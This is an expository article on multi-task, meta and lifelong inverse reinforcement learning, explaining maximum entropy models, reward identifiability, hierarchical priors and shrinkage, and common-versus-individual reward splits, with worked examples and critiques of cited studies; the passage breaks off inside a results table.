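# Multi-task, meta and lifelong inverse reinforcement learning

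## Inferring rewards from one task and from many

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each state and action, to express what an agent is trying to achieve. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting with a reward function and searching for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an early formulation of IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They had two uses in mind, teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what a natural system optimises. IRL suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can score. Gleave and Toyer give walking and driving as examples in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

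Classical IRL infers a single reward function from demonstrations of a single task. Multi-task, meta and lifelong IRL infer rewards for many tasks or many people, using what the learner finds out about one reward to help infer another. The argument for them is that demonstrations of one task reveal little about the reward.

### Two routes across a yard

Suppose an operator steers a delivery robot from a gate to a door by remote control. The *state* is the patch of ground under the robot, and an *action* is a push of the stick. The *dynamics* give the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. On dry paving a forward push always moves the robot forward, but on wet grass the wheels sometimes slip sideways. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the record of states and actions in one run. A Markov decision process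 consists of the states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and usually a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines IRL as finding the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories, given the rest of the process.

Suppose the operator's true reward is 6 for a delivered parcel, minus 1 for every minute and minus 1 for every square of grass the robot crosses. The day is dry, and later rewards count in full. The paved path takes 4 minutes and touches no grass, so its total reward, or *return*, is 6 − 4 = 2. The short cut takes 2 minutes and crosses 3 squares of grass, for a return of 6 − 2 − 3 = 1.

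### The maximum entropy model

An operator who always maximised reward would never take the short cut. Real operators sometimes would, and a method that expects perfection has no good way to read their lapses. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made room for them by assuming that a trajectory grows exponentially more likely as its return rises:

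$$p(\tau)=\frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'}\exp(R(\tau'))$$

Here R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ, and Z, a sum over all possible trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to one. In the yard, the paved path has probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73, and the short cut has about 0.27. Both routes deliver the parcel, so its 6 points cancel, and only the difference between the returns affects the choice.

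The principle of maximum entropy justifies the exponential form. Each trajectory τ has feature counts f(τ), here its deliveries, minutes and squares of grass, and its return is a weighted sum θ·f(τ), with true weights θ = (6, −1, −1). Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the average feature counts in the demonstrations. The exponential one has the highest entropy, so choosing it adds no assumptions beyond those averages.

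To fit the weights, a learner looks for the θ that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The loss for one trajectory is −log p(τ) = log Z − θ·f(τ), and the derivative of log Z is the average feature count that the model predicts. Averaged over the demonstrations D, the gradient of the loss is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[f(\tau)]-\bar f_D$$

or expected minus demonstrated feature counts. (Ziebart and colleagues maximise the likelihood rather than minimise a loss, so their difference has the opposite sign.) If the model expects more grass than the operator crossed, a step downhill lowers the weight on grass. Learning stops when the two averages agree. The same idea carries over to a neural network that computes rewards directly from images: Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare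 expected with demonstrated visits to states and pass the difference back through the network.

The simple formula is exact only when actions have certain outcomes. One might extend it to wet grass by multiplying in the probability of each slip, but Gleave and Toyer warn that this makes the modelled agent risk-seeking, as though it could choose to be lucky. Take a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, against a sure return of 5. The extended formula gives the gamble a probability of about 0.94, though its average return is only 1. *Maximum causal entropy* IRL, the version that most later work builds on, avoids the fault by averaging over outcomes before it compares actions:

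$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big),\quad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\quad V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, V is a softened maximum of Q over the actions, and s′ is the next state. The gamble's probability falls to about 0.02. When outcomes are certain, both versions give the same result.

### Why one task rarely settles the reward

A learner now receives 100 recorded runs, 73 of them on the paved path, but not the operator's weights. It starts with all weights at zero, which makes both routes equally likely and gives an average of 3 minutes and 1.5 squares of grass per run. The recordings average 3.46 minutes and 0.81 squares, so gradient descent raises the weight on minutes and lowers the weight on grass, converging at about +0.15 per minute and −0.23 per square. These weights reproduce the split of 73 to 27, but the positive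 weight on minutes also rewards the operator for taking longer.

The fitting worked correctly, but infinitely many sets of weights put the paved path one point ahead, and all of them fit the recordings equally well. The problem is worse under the older assumption of a perfect demonstrator, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. The maximum entropy model excludes a zero reward here, since that reward would predict an even split. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a recent textbook, still calls the problem inherently ill-posed.

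Part of this ambiguity has an exact description. *Potential shaping* takes any function Φ of the state, zero at the end of a run, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Along a run, each intermediate Φ is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total reward of every run from the same starting state therefore shifts by −Φ(start), and the best behaviour stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other change apart from positive rescaling can change which policy is best in some environment. In the yard, with its two separate routes, the dawdling reward is the true reward after potential shaping. Rescaling, unlike shaping, changes the probabilities of noisy choices. Doubling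 all the true rewards keeps the paved path best but raises its probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

More recordings of the same yard would not help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. If the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model, the data cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, by how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes when the average stays the same, or by their values in places that no run can reach. A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals less, because it may never enter large parts of the environment. If the operator never drives near the pond, the reward there could be almost anything, as long as it is too low to make going there worthwhile.

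In practice, data are limited. *Coverage*, meaning which states and actions the demonstrations visit and how often, is usually thin, and Arora and Doshi note that a learner must often extrapolate from a fraction of the state space to the whole. Xu and colleagues give the example of opening doors, where it is impractical to record a demonstration for every type of knob. Even a toy problem can require many demonstrations. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a 9 × 9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver, and had the learner infer a separate reward for each cell. Even in the best of five runs, ordinary single-task IRL needed at least 50 trajectories to find a good policy, and with 100 trajectories several runs still ended with negative total reward.

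### What a second task adds

In the back yard, the paved path takes 6 minutes, and the short cut still takes 2 minutes and crosses 3 squares of grass. The operator's true returns are now 0 for the paved path and 1 for the short cut, so the operator takes the short cut 73% of the time. The dawdling reward, carried over from the front yard, predicts the paved path 79% of the time. A few dozen runs would show that this reward is wrong. To match the operator's choices in the front yard, 2 × (weight on minutes) − 3 × (weight on grass) must equal 1. To match them in the back yard, 4 × (weight on minutes) − 3 × (weight on grass) must equal −1. The only solution is −1 for both weights, which are the operator's real weights. The value of the parcel stays unknown, because every run in both yards delivers it.

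That argument holds only if the two yards share one reward. Skalse and colleagues likewise point to data from several environments as a way to reduce ambiguity. Ziebart and colleagues had also assumed a shared reward in their study of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, tracked by GPS for twelve weeks. Each trip had its own destination and so, strictly, its own decision process. They assumed that the weights on road types, speeds and turns did not depend on the destination, and learned one set for all drivers and trips. On 7,403 withheld trips, the model's most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest road. The best rival IRL method reached 77.7%, so most of the gain came from learning preferences and little from using the maximum entropy model.

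Pooling all the demonstrations works badly when the tasks have different rewards. Gleave and Habryka's grid had three reward functions, which agreed about dirt, grass and lava but disagreed about gold and silver. When they inferred one reward from all the demonstrations, the resulting policy never earned a positive total on either of the two tasks that valued only one metal. This is *negative transfer*, in which using data from other tasks worsens results on a task. Their multi-task method kept a separate reward for each task but drew the rewards towards one another. With two trajectories from the target task and 1,000 from each of the other two, it found a near-optimal policy in all five runs. The method therefore needs few demonstrations of the new task, but not few in total. They add that if the rewards had nothing in common, no method could beat running single-task IRL repeatedly.

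### Tasks, demonstrators and intentions

A *task* is one reward function to be inferred, together with the environment in which somebody demonstrated it. A *demonstrator* is the person, animal or program whose behaviour the data record. An *intention* is the unlabelled reward function behind a demonstration. The number of demonstrators in a dataset does not determine the number of tasks or intentions. An operator who hurries when delivering hot food in the morning and avoids the lawn when delivering parcels in the afternoon has two intentions, and an average of the two rewards may describe neither. Two operators who trade minutes against squares of grass at the same rate share one intention, so a learner can pool their runs even if they chose different routes. Gleave and Habryka observe that people who perform nominally the same task bring their own preferences and styles to it, so a shared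 job title is weaker evidence of a shared intention than it seems.

If every run is tagged, for example as "hot food" or "parcel", the tags identify which runs share a reward, and the learner only has to set how much the rewards should influence one another. If the runs are untagged and reflect mixed intentions, the learner must group them and infer the rewards together, because each depends on the other. Most methods for this case cluster the demonstrations.

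In the lifelong setting, tasks arrive in sequence, with or without labels. The learner has to infer a reward for the current task before it has seen later ones, and it may no longer have the demonstrations from earlier tasks. It needs to store knowledge that helps with new tasks while retaining what it learned about old ones.

### What counts as success

Researchers in this field have different aims, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. Some want to fit the observed tasks better, using data from the other tasks where data on one is sparse. Xu and colleagues use the observed tasks only for *meta-training*, in which a learner practises inferring rewards so that it can later infer the reward of a new task from one or a few demonstrations (*few-shot inference*). Others want the grouping itself, such as a sorting of demonstrations by type of driver. Still others want to predict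 what people will do after the environment changes. The dawdling reward was useless for this despite fitting the front yard perfectly, though it would have been good enough for imitation in an unchanged environment. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) exploits the fact that imitation doesn't require the true reward. Its algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, yet the policy it learns performs nearly as well as the expert by that unknown reward.

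The usual yardstick is the *expected value difference* (EVD), the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one:

$$\mathrm{EVD}=V_R\big(\pi^*_R\big)-V_R\big(\pi^*_{\hat R}\big)$$

R is the true reward, R̂ is the inferred reward, π* is the best policy under the reward in its subscript, and V_R is a policy's expected return under the true reward. In the front yard, the best policy takes the paved path under both the true reward and the dawdling reward, so the EVD is 0. In the back yard, the best policy under the dawdling reward takes a route worth 0 under the true reward when a route worth 1 is available, so the EVD is 1. An EVD figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which environment it was measured in.

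Arora and Doshi describe a close relative of this measure, called "inverse learning error", and explain why simpler comparisons mislead. Two reward functions can have very different values and still produce identical behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree also misleads, because a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. Computing EVD requires knowing the true reward, so its use is largely confined to simulations. Studies of real people, such as taxi drivers, have to test how well the learned reward predicts withheld trajectories instead. A reward that is wrong about what a driver values can pass that test as long as the roads stay the same.

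## A shared prior over reward functions

A *hierarchical model* is a compromise between fitting a separate reward to each task and fitting one reward to all of them. It treats the tasks' rewards as draws from one population, and it estimates that population from the same demonstrations as the individual rewards:

$$\phi\sim\eta,\qquad R_m\sim p(R\mid\phi),\qquad D_m\sim p(D\mid R_m)$$

Here R_m is the reward of task m and D_m is its set of demonstrations. The parameters φ describe the population, for example by the mean and variance of each reward weight. The *hyperprior* η is the learner's belief about φ before it has any data, and p(D | R) is an ordinary IRL model such as maximum entropy.

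Demonstrations of one task carry information about another only if the learner is uncertain about φ. Demonstrations of the first task change the learner's estimate of the population, which changes what it expects of the second task.

### How far to pull an estimate

Suppose a delivery firm employs many robot operators, and each has a personal dislike of grass. Across operators, the points lost per square average 2, with a variance of 1. A learner fits a new operator's runs and arrives at a raw estimate of 4.5. One demonstration gives an estimate with a noise variance of 4, and n demonstrations reduce that to 4/n. If both the population and the noise are Gaussian, the best estimate is a weighted average of the raw figure x and the population mean μ:

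$$\hat\theta=\mu+w(x-\mu),\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

where τ² is the population variance and σ² is the noise variance of one demonstration. With one demonstration, w is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the estimate is 2 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.5. If sixteen demonstrations had produced the same raw figure, w would be 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the estimate 4.0. Statisticians call this pull towards the mean *shrinkage*.

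*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Fairall and Glinnan, 2026) gives the expected squared error of such an estimate as (1 − w)²τ² + w²σ²/n. The first term is the error from moving the estimate towards the mean, and the second is the error from the remaining noise. With one demonstration, the total is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, compared with 4 for the raw estimate. With sixteen, it is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, compared with 0.25. Shrinkage therefore reduces the error by four fifths with one demonstration, but by only one fifth with sixteen.

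In practice the learner must also estimate the population mean. With a flat prior on the mean, Fairall and Glinnan's formula weights each task's raw estimate in proportion to its w. A task with sixteen demonstrations counts only four times as much as a task with one (w = 0.8 against 0.2), because even a perfectly measured task is only one draw from the population.

The formula for w assumes that noise falls as demonstrations accumulate, but for some ambiguities in IRL it never does. No number of runs in the front yard can separate an operator's dislike of minutes from a dislike of grass, so along that direction the noise stays infinite, w stays at zero and the estimate comes entirely from the population. This helps if other tasks took place in yards that separate the two. If every task has the same ambiguity, the estimate along that direction comes from the hyperprior alone.

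### Sampling rewards and policies together

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, gave IRL this hierarchical form. Their prior covers policies as well as rewards, since two demonstrators may want the same thing and differ in how reliably they pursue it:

$$(\psi,\xi)\sim\eta,\qquad R_m\sim\psi,\qquad \pi_m\sim\xi(\cdot\mid R_m)$$

The distribution ψ generates rewards, and ξ generates a policy given the reward. In the main example, the policy is a *softmax*, π_m(a | s) ∝ exp(c_m Q*_m(s, a)), where Q* is the value of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. The number c_m measures the demonstrator's consistency: at zero it acts at random, and at high values it almost always picks the best action. c_m follows a Gamma distribution, and the reward follows a Dirichlet distribution, so the reward is a set of non-negative numbers, one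 per state, that add up to one. This total is fixed because doubling every reward has the same effect on a softmax policy as doubling c_m, so without a fixed scale the learner could not distinguish a strong preference from a consistent demonstrator.

Their simplest algorithm guesses populations and keeps score:

1. Draw a candidate population from the hyperprior, meaning one set of Dirichlet parameters and one set of Gamma parameters.
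2. For each task, draw a reward and a value of c from that candidate, and work out the softmax policy they imply.
3. Compute p_m, the probability that this policy gives to the actions in task m's demonstration.
4. After K rounds, weight each round by the product of its p_m over all tasks, divided by the sum of those products over all rounds. The estimate of a task's reward is the weighted average of the rewards drawn for it.

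The product in the last step links the tasks. Suppose the first round gives two tasks' demonstrations probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the second round gives them 0.5 and 0.01. The products are 0.06 and 0.005, so the first round receives 92% of the weight, even for the first task, whose demonstrations were more probable in the second round. With only two rounds, much of this is luck in the individual draws, but the luck averages out over very many rounds, and a round's weight then depends on how well its population suits the whole set of tasks.

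Blind guessing takes a lot of computation because each round solves one planning problem per task, so 10,000 rounds with 20 tasks require 200,000 solutions. With long demonstrations, nearly every guess has a negligible product. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also tried a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which proposes changes to the current guess and tends to keep those that fit better. On a small test problem, a five-state chain, a single run of the sampler did slightly better than blind guessing.

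They found the softmax assumption "rather awkward and hard to justify", and their second model does without it. This model infers policies first, directly from the recorded actions, and then looks for rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. For a policy π and a tolerance ε, the candidates are

$$\mathcal R^{\pi}_{\varepsilon}=\{R:\ \max_s\,[V^*_R(s)-V^{\pi}_R(s)]<\varepsilon\}$$

that is, every reward under which the demonstrator gives up less than ε by following π. A prior on ε, such as an exponential distribution, expresses how competent the learner expects demonstrators to be. The algorithm samples K policies, computes the loss of each under each candidate reward, and averages over ε. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the same order, policies before rewards, for demonstrations from several groups of interacting agents.

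For a finite set of candidate rewards between 0 and 1, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove that the expected error in the value function is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt K}\Big(2+\tfrac12\sqrt{\ln K}\Big)$$

With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 sampled policies, the bound is about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 20. It covers only the error from sampling too few policies, not whether the demonstrations identify the reward. A constant reward belongs to the candidate set of every policy, and only the prior over rewards can give it a low weight. The softmax model, like maximum entropy IRL, partly protects against this problem.

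In experiments on chain problems, the researchers divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks. The advantage of the multi-task prior over a plain imitator grew with the number of tasks. With long demonstrations of a single task, the policy-first model consistently beat the imitator, while the blind sampler for the softmax model converged slowly.

A harder test used randomly generated environments, with one 50-step demonstration per task. With 20 tasks, a "flat" Bayesian model, which assumes one common reward, produced better policies than the demonstrators', and the hierarchical model did better still. As the number of tasks grew, the hierarchical model's advantage increased and the flat model slowly got worse. This is good evidence that the method can learn a population, but the conditions were favourable. The task rewards came from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters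 came from a Gamma distribution, which is the kind of structure the method assumes. Gleave and Habryka judged the method's inference intractable even for finite environments of moderate size.

### From a prior to a penalty

A learner that wants only the most probable rewards, and not the whole distribution, can skip the sampling. The negative logarithm of a Gaussian density is, apart from a constant, the squared distance from the mean divided by twice the variance. Adding that term to an ordinary IRL loss gives the effect of a Gaussian prior. Gleave and Habryka did this within maximum causal entropy IRL. For task i with N_i demonstrations,

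$$L_i(\theta_i)=-\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\log p\big(\tau_i^{(j)}\mid\theta_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

where θ̄ is the mean of the current weights over all tasks and λ corresponds to 1/τ². (Their paper puts a plus sign between the log-likelihood itself and the penalty, but its gradient has the signs that this version implies.) The gradient is the familiar difference between expected and demonstrated feature counts, with one extra term:

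$$\nabla L_i=N_i\big(\mathbb E_{\theta_i}[f]-\bar f_i\big)+\lambda(\theta_i-\bar\theta)$$

Gleave and Habryka's printed gradient averages over the demonstrations and so lacks the factor N_i, which matters for the Bayesian interpretation. With the factor, the pull toward the mean weakens as a task's demonstrations accumulate, and a task with few demonstrations hardly moves the mean because its weights already lie close to it. Averaging removes this dependence, so a given λ pulls as hard on a task with 1,000 demonstrations as on a task with one.

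Gleave and Habryka ran their test in the gridworld described earlier. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1, and entering lava loses 10 points. In task A, silver is worth 1 and gold 0. Task B swaps these values, and in task A+B both are worth 1. They summarise the result as needing one demonstration where single-task IRL needs hundreds. But one was enough only in the best of their five runs, and "hundreds" is an extrapolation, since they tried no more than 100 trajectories from the target task.

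With no trajectories from the target task, every method failed on A and on B, because the average of the other two tasks' rewards favors the wrong metal. If A is the target, that average values gold at 1 and silver at 0.5, so an agent that relies on it goes after gold, which is worthless in A. A single demonstration can correct this, because the prior already includes the penalty for lava and the values for the rest of the map, so the agent only has to learn which metal to collect.

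The result depends on λ when data are scarce. Of the values 0.01, 0.1 and 1, 0.1 gave the highest mean and the least variation between runs. The estimates were noisy at 0.01, and results were also erratic at 1. Gleave and Habryka conjecture that the stronger penalty made the method too sensitive to the particular trajectories seen in the other tasks. By 20 trajectories, all three settings were near-optimal. Gleave and Habryka judged the settings by the true reward, which a real user would not have. A full hierarchical model can learn the prior's spread instead, though it has very little to learn from with only three tasks.

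Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, start from a single person who performs several tasks. They suppose that this person has a baseline reward r_b for each state and changes it as little as possible to suit the task at hand. Their objective fits the baseline and all the task rewards at once:

$$\min_{r_b,\,r_1,\dots,r_M}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[L_{\mathrm{IRL}}(\zeta_i,r_i)+D(r_i,r_b)\Big]$$

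where ζ_i is the set of demonstrations for task i, the first term measures how badly r_i explains them, and D measures how far r_i departs from the baseline. A squared distance for D would again be a Gaussian prior. Li and Burdick compared four measures, and the choice expresses a belief about how tasks differ. The *Huber loss* is quadratic for differences up to 1 and linear beyond that, so it tolerates a large change at a few states, such as a new destination, better than a squared distance does.

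They tested the measures on simulated terrain with randomly placed hills, where the cost of crossing each region was the same for every task and only the goal changed. With 1 to 16 tasks and up to ten trajectories per task, sharing significantly improved the correlation between inferred and true rewards. Huber loss did best on average. An entropy measure did very badly, probably because the entropy of the differences falls when one difference becomes enormous, so low entropy does not keep the rewards close together.

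Their second test used patients with spinal cord injuries, who shifted their weight on a force plate in up to eight instructed directions. Correlations between the inferred reward and an ideal reward for the instruction ranged from about −0.39 to 0.50. Li and Burdick attribute the spread to the patients' varying ability to follow different directions. But poor inference would produce the same pattern, and they report no comparison without the shared baseline, so this test does not show that the baseline helped.

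Both penalties compare rewards one weight or one state at a time. They therefore pull a task's reward towards the average wherever the task has no demonstrations, even if its behaviour elsewhere closely resembles that of one other task. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead make a low-rank assumption, under which every agent's choice probabilities combine the same few patterns in different proportions. An agent's proportions can be estimated from the states it visits and used to predict its choices in states that only other agents visited. A hierarchical prior can do something similar if it also learns which rewards are correlated across tasks, but a plain squared distance cannot.

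### Rare tasks and mixed populations

Every method with a common centre assumes that the tasks are *exchangeable*, meaning that the learner expects the same of every task before seeing any data. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) illustrates the risk with batting averages from the 1970 baseball season. After 45 attempts each, 18 players had a grand average of 0.265. Shrinking every player's average towards it cut the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season by more than two thirds. But Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, had an average of 0.400 at that point, which shrinkage lowered to 0.294. He went on to hit 0.346, so the adjusted figure was too low by about as much as the raw one was too high.

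James and Stein proved that, for four or more independent Gaussian estimates with equal noise, their version of shrinkage lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. The tasks need not come from one population. But the guarantee covers only the total, and the estimate for an unusual task can get worse while the others improve. Although IRL estimates rarely meet the theorem's conditions exactly, a low average loss across tasks may likewise hide one badly inferred reward.

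By Fairall and Glinnan's condition for a single group, shrinkage with the weight w given above harms a robot operator whose true penalty lies further from the mean than √(2τ² + σ²/n). With one demonstration, this threshold is 2.45, and about 1.4% of a Gaussian population lies beyond it. With sixteen, it is 1.5, and 13% lies beyond it. Shrinkage therefore harms more operators as the data increase, although the harm becomes small.

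Now suppose the firm has two kinds of operator in equal numbers. On average, one kind loses 0 points per square of grass and the other loses 4, with a variance of 1 within each kind. The overall mean is still 2, but the variance is 5. The table gives the expected squared error in each case.

| Case | 1 demonstration | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---:|---:|
| No sharing | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| One population, shared prior | 0.80 | 0.20 |
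| Same prior, for an operator whose true penalty is 5 | 5.92 | 0.52 |
| Two populations, one prior with variance 1 | 3.36 | 0.36 |
| Two populations, one prior with variance 5 | 2.22 | 0.24 |
| Two populations, a separate prior for each | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Once there are sixteen demonstrations, a prior with its variance fixed at the wrong value does worse than no sharing. Estimating the variance avoids this, because the estimate reflects the wide spread of operators and so weakens the pull towards the centre. But it also loses much of the benefit of sharing, because few operators are near that centre and the learner hardly uses the similarity between operators of the same kind.

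Valton, Wise and Robinson (2020), in *Recommendations for Bayesian hierarchical model specifications for case-control studies in mental health*, measured a related effect in simulated patients and controls. They estimated learning rates and choice consistency rather than rewards, but the hierarchical structure is the same. With 50 people per group and 200 trials each, a shared prior understated the difference between the groups by 29%, while separate priors overstated it by 8%. With 40 trials, the errors were 64% and 28%. With 200 trials, the shared prior also missed more real differences (6.0% against 1.8%) but produced fewer false positives (0.5% against 2.7%). When IRL is used to compare two groups' rewards, a shared prior is therefore likely to bias the result towards finding no difference.

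Separate priors require group labels. Valton and colleagues also found that a standard measure of model fit did not reliably identify the better structure. Adding a third level, a population of groups, does not help a study with two groups, because two are too few to estimate how groups vary. If the groups are unlabelled, the learner has to infer them along with the rewards. For example, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a Dirichlet process prior, which does not fix the number of groups in advance.

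## Separating what all demonstrators want from what each one wants

With a shared prior, the population average is only an aid to estimating individual rewards. Sometimes the common part is itself the thing sought. It may be a goal that every demonstrator pursues in a different style, or a set of unstated norms, such as not breaking things, that people observe whatever they are doing. The usual model adds two functions:

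$$R_i(s,a)=R_0(s,a)+\tilde R_i(s,a)$$

Here R_i is the whole reward behind the behaviour of demonstrator i (or behind task i), R_0 is the part common to all of them, and R̃_i is the part specific to i.

### Why the split is not unique

Demonstrations depend only on the sum R_i = R_0 + R̃_i. Adding any function g to R_0 and subtracting it from every R̃_i leaves every R_i unchanged, so no amount of data can determine which split is correct. If all robot operators dislike grass, the dislike could be a shared norm or a personal taste they all happen to have.

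Learners usually choose a split by penalising large individual parts. Suppose three operators lose 1, 1 and 4 points per square of grass. A squared penalty puts the common value at the mean, 2, and leaves individual parts of −1, −1 and 2. An absolute penalty puts it at the median, 1, and leaves 0, 0 and 3. In both splits, the common and individual parts add up to exactly the points each operator loses.

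It would therefore be misleading to report that the operators "share" a penalty of 2 points, a figure that none of them holds. If the third operator's penalty rose from 4 to 7, the mean would rise to 3 although the other two had not changed. With values of −1, −1 and 5, the squared penalty would even give a common value of +1, the opposite sign to that of two operators out of three. The whole rewards R_i do not depend on the split, so a claim about shared values is safer if it rests on them, for example on whether all of them have the same sign. (They still have the ambiguities of any inferred reward, such as potential shaping.)

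### One goal, several styles

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, relied on a penalty. They consider people who do the same job in different styles, as tennis players all try to win but some rush the net and others wait for errors. The common part is the goal, and each individual part is a style, with a weight α_i that the user sets:

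$$R_i=R_0+\alpha_i\tilde R_i$$

One neural network computes R_0, and a separate network computes R̃_i for each style. The method assumes that all demonstrators prioritize the goal over their style, and it requires each demonstration to be labeled with its style.

Training builds on *adversarial IRL*, which avoids summing over all possible trajectories. It trains a policy π_i to imitate the demonstrations, together with a classifier that estimates the probability that a given step came from a demonstrator and not from the policy:

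$$C_i(s,a)=\frac{\exp R_i(s,a)}{\exp R_i(s,a)+\pi_i(a\mid s)}$$

The only adjustable part of the classifier is the reward, so learning to classify means learning a reward. The policy then trains on that reward, which makes the classifier's job harder, and the two take turns. Chen and colleagues adjust the reward networks to maximise

$$\sum_i\Big[\mathbb E_{\text{demos}}\log C_i+\mathbb E_{\pi_i}\log(1-C_i)-\alpha_i\,\mathbb E\,\lVert\tilde R_i\rVert_2\Big]$$

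The first two terms favor correct classification, and the third keeps the style rewards small so that R_0 learns whatever the styles have in common. In an earlier version of the objective, each style had a complete reward network, and R_0 learned only by being compared with those networks. This was inefficient because an untrained R_0 hindered the other networks. In the final version, R_0 learns directly from the classification errors of every style. The "distillation" in the title refers to this transfer of common knowledge into one network.

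The paper calls the third term L2 regularisation, which normally means a squared penalty, but the printed formula has no square. For a single number, the unsquared norm is the absolute value, so the printed version pulls the common reward towards a median rather than towards a mean, as a squared version would.

The researchers simulated 20 styles of balancing a pole on a cart and two gaits, hopping and crawling, for a one-legged robot. For the pole, the learned common reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true goal, compared with 0.51 for ordinary adversarial IRL, which mixed the goal with some of the styles. For the one-legged robot, the figures were 0.943 and 0.89. The gain in recovering the 20 pole-balancing styles was smaller, with an average correlation of 0.779, compared with 0.635 when adversarial IRL learned each style separately. The reported p-value of 0.043 comes from a one-sided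 test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09.

These conditions suited the method. Chen and colleagues trained the demonstrators on a goal reward plus a style reward, the same additive form that the learner assumes. It also helped that some demonstrators leaned the pole to the left and others to the right. If all 20 had leaned it left, the penalty would have put the lean in the common part of the reward, and the learner would have treated it as part of the goal.

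They also recorded ten people guiding a robot arm through three table tennis strokes (push, slice and topspin). After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The common reward averaged 1.476 on successful demonstrations and 1.284 on copies altered so that the return failed, so it had learned something about returning the ball. But the ten people's true rewards are unknown, so this experiment cannot show whether the split between goal and style was right. Some of the same researchers later reused the split in FLAIR, a system for demonstrators who arrive one after another.

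### Norms that hold across tasks

Another way to fix the split is to give the learner one of the parts. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, assume that the task-specific part is known. They argue that it is fairly easy to write a reward for a mopped floor, and much harder to write one for everything else a household robot should do while mopping, such as handle fragile objects gently, save electricity and close cupboard doors. They call this second part the *common-sense reward*. It is shared across tasks and covers how the robot pursues its goals, while the task-specific parts are the goals themselves. Because the goals are fixed, no reward can shift between the two parts.

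The method is again adversarial IRL. Each task has its own policy, and the reward in each task's classifier is the known task reward plus the output of a network f that all tasks share. Early in training, f is mostly noise and can interfere with learning the task, so the method multiplies it by the fraction of the maximum task reward that the policy currently earns.

They tested it on Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, with two invented norms: moving the hand at a set speed, and keeping the total size of the motor commands near a set value. Neither norm depends on the job. When they trained on a single job with a single target position, the imitating agent picked up the norm, but a new agent trained from scratch on the learned reward, for the same job and target, did not. For the speed norm, the learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one.

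This is less surprising given how adversarial training works. The reward and the agent change together, and at each stage the reward only has to separate the current agent from the expert well enough to push the agent in the right direction. The imitator was trained on a long series of such rewards. A new agent gets only the last one, which was fitted to an agent that already behaved much like the expert, so it may not guide a beginner. Training on a single task also lets the reward depend on irrelevant features. If the expert always reaches for the same spot, the arm's position may identify the expert just as reliably as its speed does.

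Training on several tasks at once makes such clues unreliable, because f has to work in the classifier of every task. The researchers increased the variety in two steps. With five target positions for the same job, new agents reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed on new targets, but only 20% to 50% on other jobs. Variety seems to matter more than quantity here, since the five-target learner had 50,000 demonstrations in total and the single-target learner had 60,000. They then trained on six jobs with five targets each and tested the reward on a job that was not among them:

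| Agent on the new job | Speed | Success | Command size | Success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained on the true norm | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
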